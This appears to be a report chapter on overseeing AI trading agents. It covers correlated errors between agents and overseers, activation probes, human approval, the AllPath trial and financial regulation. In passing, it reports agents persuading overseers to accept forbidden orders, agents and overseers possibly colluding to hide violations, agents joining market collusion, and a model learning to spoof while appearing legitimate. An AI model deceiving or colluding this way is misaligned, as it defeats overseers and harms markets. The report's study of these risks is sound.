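Reliability estimates that ignore shared errors can be very misleading. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal to make AI systems reliable by having several agents vote, claims that 11 agents with a 5 per cent error rate could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But at that correlation, its own formula puts the upper limit on the group's error rate at 4.95 per cent, barely below the 5 per cent of a single agent.

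### Whether agents can influence the verdict

An agent's explanation can expose the overseer to the agent's mistake. In Luo and colleagues' test, Claude Fable accepted more than twice as many forbidden orders after reading the trader's explanation.

A firm could withhold the agent's explanations and give the overseer only the order, the rules and the broker's records. This gives the agent less opportunity to persuade the overseer, but some orders are acceptable only because of a fact the agent knows. Alternatively, the overseer can treat the agent's explanation as a claim to check. If the agent says that put options insure shares the account owns, the overseer can look up the shares in the broker's records.

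An agent and an overseer might also cooperate to hide a violation. Dung and Mai list this among their conditions for failure, but only as a hypothesis. Shared errors are a more immediate concern because they require no cooperation.

### A different model or different information

The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to use a model from another company as the overseer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) provides some support for this. It found that agents running on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 tended to make different kinds of mistakes. For example, Mistral's mistakes included arithmetic errors in refunds, while Kimi's were mainly policy violations.

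But two models can tend to make different mistakes and still fail on many of the same cases. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 6.6 on the second. Using a different type of model may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, another kind of AI judge, often erred in the same places as language models.

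Mixing strong and weak models made the judges' errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Weaker judges can have this effect simply by making many errors of their own. The mixed group's majority verdict was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

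Giving overseers different information is a more promising remedy, because two overseers with the same incomplete evidence may both reach the wrong verdict even if they reason differently. In tests on payments, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors relying on the same evidence tended to fail together, and that separate sources and a fixed program helped. A trading firm could have one overseer compare an order with the broker's records and another examine the log of documents the trading agent had read.

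### Reading the agent's internal state

Researchers at Barclays have tried monitoring agents with information that doesn't depend on what the agents write or do. Their research setup flags risky actions before an agent takes them, according to *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026).

As a language model processes text, its layers produce numbers called activations. The Barclays system takes these numbers just before the model acts and breaks them down into features, which are patterns that people can try to label. One feature is associated with text about passwords. A simple classifier, called a probe, combines the features to estimate whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. The system could use this estimate to allow the call, block it or send it for review.

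*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) tested the method on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probe caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, or about 70 per cent. About three in ten of its high-risk warnings were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 90.3 per cent for GPT-OSS and 88.5 per cent for Gemma, but most calls were low risk, so labelling every call "low" would have scored 88.8 and 86.7 per cent.

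High-risk calls in this test covered actions such as logging in, sending messages outside the system and running dangerous commands, and were not necessarily violations. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using groups of keywords, so a gate could apply the same keywords to a proposed call without reading the model's internal state.

The method would be more valuable if it could detect something an order doesn't show, such as an intention to manipulate the market. Early evidence suggests this may be possible. *A Push Down the Mountain* found 17 to 24 internal features that separated agents that went along with collusion from those that did not. But *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) cautions that what such a signal means for an agent's actions depends on the agent's surroundings, so a firm would have to recalibrate the probe for its own trading system.

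An agent's internal states may also give no warning of an honest mistake. A probe for intent to break the rule might have found nothing when GPT-5.4 miscalculated its solana holding, but a position cap in code would have stopped the order.

Tatsat and Shater did not measure whether the probe makes the same mistakes as an overseer that reads orders. Many firms also couldn't use the method on their current agents, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers access to their leading models' activations.

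### When checking is easier than trading

Supporters of AI overseers can also argue that a model doesn't have to be good at a task to check the result. Finding a profitable trade among thousands of shares is hard, but checking that it stays under a 5 per cent cap takes one division. An overseer might therefore catch mistakes it would have made as the trader. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks that are easier to check than to do, but add that similarity between models may still matter.

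Whether checking is easier depends on the rule:

| What the overseer checks | What the check takes | Easier than trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Position cap, price collar or permitted assets | A comparison with accurate records | Yes |
| Information barrier | A complete log of what the agent read | Yes, if someone has labelled the documents correctly |
| An agent's reason for an exception | Looking up the facts it cites | Usually |
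| Spoofing | Working out the purpose of a series of orders | Often not |
| Whether unpublished information is material | Predicting how the price would react to it | No |

The last row is the clearest exception, because the overseer has to make much the same prediction as a trader who wants to profit from the information. If both run on similar models, they may both underestimate the effect.

The easiest rules to check are those that fixed code can enforce. Code also avoids many shared errors because it doesn't rely on a language model's reasoning. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio in a different way. It warns that shared model errors could turn them into "a single hidden bet", and recommends combining several language models with fixed programs. Fixed programs give less protection if a language model wrote them and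 nobody tested them, or if they use the same faulty price as the agents.

A language-model overseer is most useful for checks between these extremes, such as verifying an agent's explanation against news reports and account records. For the hardest rules, a firm has less reason to expect the overseer to catch what the agent missed.

### Many traders, few models

Shared errors can also cause harm even when every overseer does its job correctly. Suppose 1,000 firms run trading agents on the same model, and all the agents interpret an ambiguous government budget as bad news. Each sells $2 million of the country's bonds, which is well within its firm's limits. Together, they sell $2 billion within minutes, and the falling price may lead other agents to sell too.

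No firm's overseer can detect this in advance. It has access only to its own firm's orders and has no information about the other 999 firms' orders or which models they use. Even a more accurate overseer would approve the sale because the order breaks none of the firm's rules.

The Bank of England has identified this as a risk. Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has warned of a "monoculture" in which firms no longer have a financial incentive to use alternative models, according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist with no trading experience. In April, the committee concluded that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could increase rapidly.

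Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring illustrates how shared judgments can lead many firms to reject the same applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received none (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of the difference is reasonable, because good recruiters would also agree that certain applicants were unsuitable. But applicants whom the models wrongly ranked low had less chance of an interview elsewhere than they would have had if the firms had judged them independently.

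Agents that run on the same model may not make the same trades, since their owners can give them different instructions, data and time horizons. The CNA commentary doesn't measure how similarly such agents trade. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, hundreds of agents that behaved like one model nearly doubled the price drop after a large sale, but the researchers had built that similarity into the simulated market.

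An overseer could worsen a fall in bond prices if many firms rely on it. If it wrongly classified purchases of the falling bonds as speculative, it would block buyers at many firms at once, even though their purchases could have slowed the fall.

Someone who can see the whole market is more likely to notice the pattern. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools for agents, as part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Such a survey can show what developers enable agents to do, but not whether many agents are selling the same bond. An exchange can see the orders but usually doesn't know which model produced them. The CNA commentary suggests that AI companies should disclose how much their customers use their models for trading, and points out that surveys of regulated firms miss individuals who build their own agents.

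A market-wide halt doesn't require anyone to identify the models. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a newsletter article, reports that the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden called on regulators in June 2026 to consider circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Wang and Saxena's simulation gives the idea some support, because a ten-minute freeze on all new orders prevented crashes that the agents' individual loss limits had not prevented.

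## Who checks the overseer, and who answers for it

A kill switch for a whole market could also go wrong. It might halt trading for no good reason or fail to halt it in a crash, so someone would have to check it. The same problem arises with every governance agent, and it leads to a regress:

1. An agent that can make serious mistakes needs an overseer.
2. The overseer can make serious mistakes too.
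3. The overseer therefore needs another overseer, and so on.

A firm can't eliminate mistakes by adding overseers, even if no two overseers tend to make the same ones. Suppose agents propose 1,000 orders, of which 100 break a rule. Each overseer misjudges 5 per cent of the orders it reads, and reads only those the previous overseer approved.

| Overseer | Violations stopped | Permitted orders refused | Permitted orders refused per violation stopped |
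|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 95 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4.75 | 42.75 | 9 |
| Third | 0.24 | 40.6 | 171 |

The third overseer refuses almost as many good orders as the first but stops only about one violation per 4,200 proposed orders. If the overseers' errors are correlated, the later ones do even worse.

The firm therefore has to stop adding overseers at some point. The final check could be code that people can inspect, a human reviewer, or an institution outside the firm.

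### Code that people can inspect

A language model needs continual oversight because nobody can predict how it will respond to every order. But a position cap takes only a few lines of code that a programmer can test with a missing price and with purchases that would bring a holding just below, exactly to and just above the cap. If the code passes, it needs another review only when someone changes it or the data it relies on.

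Even readable code needs someone to check it. AllPath, the language-model trading agent described earlier, had a strategy for buying Nvidia shares in stages, with a condition meant to stop purchases once the holding reached 12 per cent of the account. The strategy recorded its target holding of 20 per cent as 0.2, but the condition allowed purchases whenever the holding was below 12, instead of 0.12. The holding could never get near 12, so the condition could not stop any purchases.

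Anyone who read the line could have seen the mistake, but AllPath's language model found it during a nightly review and proposed a correction. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which fixed code catches a language model's mistakes.

### What AllPath's agent can change

Zhang has run AllPath since August 2026 on a practice account at live market prices. A second account mirrors Zhang's real holdings but can't send orders. A fixed program watches prices and applies the trading rules. Claude models talk to Zhang. Each night they also review the day and propose changes to those rules.

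Code limits the value of each order and the number of trades a day. The nightly review can look up prices, holdings and past trades, but it has no tool to place or approve an order. By default, it can go through at most 12 rounds of tool calls. To change a trading rule, it has to propose a revision, which must pass three checks in code:

- The strategy file is identical to the one the agent started from, so the revision can't overwrite a more recent change.
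- The version number is higher than before.
- The revision changes only the trading rules and the stated reasons for the investment.

The last check prevents the agent from giving itself permission to trade without approval or switching off a strategy's monitoring. None of the checks tests whether a revision is wise. A revision that lowered a stop-loss from $170 to $20 would pass all three.

### AllPath with and without human approval

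For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every revision from the nightly review. For the next five weeks, revisions took effect automatically if they passed the code checks.

| | Human approval | Automatic approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dates | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Revisions proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Revisions applied | 4 | 56 |
| Vetoed by Zhang | 2 | – |
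| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Time until a decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes at most |

The two vetoes had the same cause. Some chip stocks had risen well above the strategies' planned purchase prices, and the agent proposed buying closer to the market price. Zhang believed that the industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. The agent's reasoning was consistent and its revisions were valid, so the code did not reject them. None of this proves that Zhang was right about the market, and the AllPath paper doesn't report the account's returns.

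The code checks were worth having despite the zeros, because they would stop an agent from widening its own permissions if it tried. But the zeros don't show that the 56 automatic revisions were sound, because the checks don't test for that.

Zhang later disagreed with many of the automatic revisions and removed 11 of the 19 trading rules they had added, at a median of eight days after the agent added them. Zhang describes this as oversight happening later instead of disappearing. But the delay meant Zhang could only catch a bad rule after it took effect. The rule could have led to trades during those eight days, and removing it would not have reversed them.

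A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since Zhang may have been reorganising a strategy for other reasons. Four of the 11 removals also came from a single decision. On 31 August, the agent added the same kind of rule to four strategies, and on 8 September Zhang removed it from all four.

AllPath also has a drawdown limit that brings back human approval if the account falls too far. The account never fell that far, so the trial didn't test the limit.

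### Strategies that nobody was watching

AllPath's most revealing failure came from a draft label rather than a bad proposal. The program that watches prices ignores any strategy marked as a draft. All four strategies in use at the time had this label, so for several days their stop-losses could not have triggered. Every page of the website displayed the strategies as normal.

The checks in AllPath examine orders and revisions, so they could not detect this problem. If a share had fallen below its stop-loss price, the program would not have proposed a sale, and the gate would have had no order to approve or refuse. Zhang found the problem by hand and added a "not monitored" label to the display. AllPath now also shows when the program last checked prices.

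During the weeks of automatic approval, the broker's system also replied to some orders with a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded these orders as submitted, although they didn't exist, and marked five single-use trading rules as used. Zhang noticed the error while reading the journal.

In both cases a person caught what the code had missed, just as the language model had caught the faulty condition in the Nvidia strategy. On 8 September, the code cancelled three outdated revisions that a person might have missed. They were still waiting for Zhang's approval, and an old link could otherwise have applied them. The code, the model and the person each check some of the others' work, so AllPath has no final overseer.

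How far this would work elsewhere is uncertain. Zhang built the system, operated it, judged its proposals and wrote the paper with one co-author. On 12 September, about two weeks after the second veto, Zhang recorded the reason for both. The account held no real money, and the market changed between the two periods, so the trial can't show which arrangement was safer, as Zhang acknowledges. Six proposals, two of them vetoed, are also too few to estimate how often a person would normally reject one. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent.

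### When human approval is real

A person's approval is a real check if the person could have noticed a problem and refused. This requires enough time to review the order, facts beyond those the agent chose to present, and the authority to say no. Without these, the approval is nominal, since the person's name is on an order that nobody has judged.

In the sample data for AllPath's approval screen, a rule proposes buying shares in the chipmaker AMD when the price falls below $155. The price was $154.62 when the rule triggered, but $164.15 by the time the reviewer opened the request. The screen displays both prices and the 6.2 per cent difference. A reviewer who saw only the rule and the first price might approve a purchase that no longer made sense.

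If agents send one reviewer 2,000 orders in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 14.4 seconds for each, without a break. That rises to 12 minutes if code handles the routine orders and sends the reviewer only 40.

Careful review takes time, and the price moves while the order waits. AllPath's agent recorded that approvals took about 20 to 120 minutes. In one case, a rule called for a sale above $1,050 a share, and the sale went through at $1,038. Such delays may be tolerable for an investor who holds shares for months, but a market maker could not work with them.

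A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. During the weeks of automatic approval, Zhang still had to approve revisions that came from conversations with the agent, and approved 53 of the 54 that received a decision. Zhang may have asked for many of these revisions. To measure whether reviewers are paying attention, a firm could mix in test orders that break a rule but can't reach the market, and count how many the reviewers refuse.

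Psychologists have studied a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They also followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

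These findings come mostly from settings such as aviation, so they don't show how often a compliance officer would make the same mistake. But they are a reason not to count a person who reads a governance agent's verdicts as an independent check, because the person may look less closely at an order the agent has marked as safe. The firm could ask reviewers to record their own verdicts on a sample of orders before seeing the agent's.

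Regulators have begun to address the limits of human review. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. It also warns that agents might act against a firm's intentions before staff know or can intervene, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

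One response is to have AI monitor AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight reaches its limits* interprets the FSB's draft as a move in that direction. This may be the only way to cover a large number of decisions, but the monitoring AI would also need to be checked. The final version, a set of non-binding practices from October, puts more weight on people. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people.

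The trade body UK Finance (2025) points to a tension in the law. Several laws, including the EU's AI Act, contain provisions on human involvement, but firms use agents largely to avoid involving a person at each step. Risk-based triggers for human review are a compromise, but the review then depends partly on how well the trigger works. If a language model decides which orders are risky enough for a person to see, the person never reviews the risky orders it misses. A trigger in code, such as an order value above $50,000, is easier to check.

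### Institutions outside the firm

A reviewer inside a firm may share its blind spots and depends on it for a salary. *The Agentic Regulator*, the proposal by Kurshan and colleagues for detecting spoofing across a firm's agents, would add overseers that the firm doesn't control. It has four layers:

| Layer | Who would run it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The firm | Monitor each model and restrict or isolate it within milliseconds |
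| Firm-level governance | The firm | Combine data from all the firm's models and apply its policies |
| External regulation | Regulators | Look for dangerous patterns in anonymised data from many firms |
| Independent audit | Accredited auditors | Provide assurance from outside the firm |

The blocks in each layer could range from fixed rules to AI agents. Kurshan and colleagues recommend mixing designs and suppliers so that one fault or attack is less likely to disable all the blocks.

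Kurshan and colleagues use spoofing as their main example, starting with two earlier experiments. One is Byrd's reinforcement-learning trader. In the other, a model that placed orders learned to spoof while appearing to be a legitimate market maker. Researchers then trained it against a second model that tried to detect spoofing, and the first model eventually became an honest market maker. Kurshan and colleagues suggest using similar detectors within each firm. The regulator's layer would look for spoofing across firms and request a human investigation if it continued.

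One version of Kurshan and colleagues' abstract claims that this case shows the layers isolating harmful behaviour "in real time". The case only discusses how parts from earlier experiments might fit together. Nobody ran the four layers, even in a simulated market. The version on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR omits the claim and presents the framework as a proposal.

The shared layers raise questions that an experiment inside one firm couldn't answer. Regulators would host the third layer, but Kurshan and colleagues don't address who would pay for it. A flat charge on each firm could be heavy for small brokers. If firms chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason not to upset their clients.

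Protecting firms' privacy could also make manipulation harder to detect. Suppose an agent at one firm bids for 5,000 shares while a cooperating agent at another firm sells 1,000, and the first then cancels its bids. The regulator needs the time, price and size of individual orders to connect these events. Kurshan and colleagues propose sharing anonymised totals and using cryptographic methods to protect firms' data. Totals might show that many firms are selling the same bond, but they would probably hide this kind of spoofing.

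Regulators could also send compulsory updates to every firm's controls. A correction could then reach the whole market quickly, but a faulty update could spread just as fast. The shared layer would therefore need testing, a way to undo updates, and strict limits on who could issue them.

Some outside oversight already exists. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that FINRA has used AI in its market surveillance for about a decade. FINRA's systems can make mistakes too, but FINRA answers to the SEC, and the SEC answers to Congress and the courts. Though none of these institutions is always right, they can make someone explain a failure and repair the damage.

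### Who answers to the regulator

Someone is accountable for a system if they must explain what it did, can change it, and have something to lose if the explanation isn't good enough. An AI agent can generate an explanation, but it has no licence to lose and no money of its own to pay a fine, so the law holds firms and people accountable.

In the United States, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, applies this rule to AI overseers as well as the agents they watch. If a firm uses generative AI to supervise, its policies "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. The chapter also suggests deciding where people should be involved, tracking agents' actions and limiting what agents can do.

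FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply when they use language models. Later, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert listed agents that execute trades and agents that look for market manipulation among those that firms are exploring. Ruppert added that the list creates no new requirements.

Randich says that supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", while the law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that they "shift materially" once a system can act instead of only producing text. The two views are compatible because the rule still requires reasonable supervision, but supervision that is reasonable for a program that summarises documents may be far too little for one that can buy shares.

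If a broker uses a language model to look for manipulation and the model misses it, the broker can't defend itself just by saying that the model approved the trades. It would need to show that it had tested the model, kept track of which version it used, and had people check a sample of the results. The Citigroup fines show that a firm can be fined for weak controls even when one trader made the original mistake.

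The SEC has not yet stated its position on agents in retail accounts. In June 2026, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman about brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Finder found no report of a public reply. Existing rules still apply, including Rule 15c3-5 on brokers' pre-trade controls.

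The UK goes further in holding individuals responsible. Under its senior managers regime, a named executive answers for each important area of a firm. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu of the FCA says the regulator will use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents. It will also apply the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

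Managers can know they are responsible without knowing how much checking is enough. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from managers. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, noted in June that the FCA had not yet done so. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the FCA's Mills Review, published in the summer, advised against rules specific to AI but predicted that agents would put increasing pressure on the senior managers regime.

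*Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports that four British regulators repeated in November that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. The FCA then published more detailed expectations. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if another company built the system. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in normal conditions and under stress.

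A bank cannot easily pass responsibility to the supplier of its governance agent. A contract might entitle the bank to compensation, but the bank would still have to answer to the FCA. The bank therefore needs enough access to test the product, including how it performs when a data feed fails.

In the European Union, responsibility comes from several general laws. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) identifies themes that the FSB's recommendations share with the AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms' technology risks. These themes include board oversight, human oversight, documentation and control of outside suppliers. Firms that trade by algorithm must also follow RTS 6, which requires the specific limits and kill functionality described earlier.

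### Who bears a customer's loss

A broker's duty to its regulator doesn't decide who pays when a customer's agent makes a bad trade. Finder read the public disclosures of five American platforms and found that all of them place this risk on the customer:

| Platform | What the disclosures provide |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk, and the company doesn't control, supervise or audit connected agents |
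| Public | The customer must decide whether a strategy is suitable and verify instructions before activating it |
| SoFi | The customer makes the final decision on trades and bears the risk of departing from the AI-generated strategy |
| Coinbase | The customer is fully responsible for their trading |
| Webull | The customer must verify orders and monitor positions, and the company accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions |

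Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $800 of shares, but it buys $8,000. If the shares fall by 10 per cent before the customer notices, the account loses $800 instead of $80. Under terms like these, the customer bears the whole loss, even if the agent misread a clear instruction. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it doesn't cover a fall in the value of an investment.

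This arrangement is arguably reasonable when customers choose an outside agent. The broker didn't select the model, write its instructions or see its reasoning, and it might refuse to accept agents if it had to pay for every bad trade. The argument is weaker for the ready-made agents Robinhood now offers, because the company has far more control over how they work.

Terms that protect the broker also reduce its reason to spend money on preventing mistakes. Firms that charge for each transaction have a further conflict of interest, according to Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, because they may gain from an agent that trades day and night whether or not the customer benefits. Such firms would have little financial reason to offer a governance agent that refuses unnecessary trades.

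Even if a customer agrees to bear a loss, the broker still has duties to the market. If a customer's agent floods an exchange with faulty orders, the SEC can still ask why the broker's controls let them through. The customer's main protection is to set limits before the agent starts.

### A record of the overseer's decisions

To decide who was at fault, investigators need to know what the trading agent proposed, what the governance agent decided and what a person approved. FINRA suggests that firms keep records of prompts, outputs and model versions. Firms need the same records for the governance agent, because a firm that logs only its trading agents can't find out why the governance agent allowed a forbidden order.

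The consultancy Gartner calls for independent controls on guardian agents, including real-time monitoring and "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do. According to IT Brew, Gartner's analysts warn that without these controls the agents could introduce new errors and compliance problems. This is the consultancy's opinion, not a research finding. Gartner also forecasts that guardian agents will grow from less than 1 per cent of companies' spending on AI agents to 5 to 7 per cent by 2028.

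A log that nobody can alter protects against anyone trying to hide a mistake, but it doesn't make the entries true. AllPath's journal listed orders that the broker had never accepted, and making it unalterable would have preserved those false entries. A firm also has to compare the governance agent's log with the broker's records, preferably using a program that relies on neither the agent nor its data feed.
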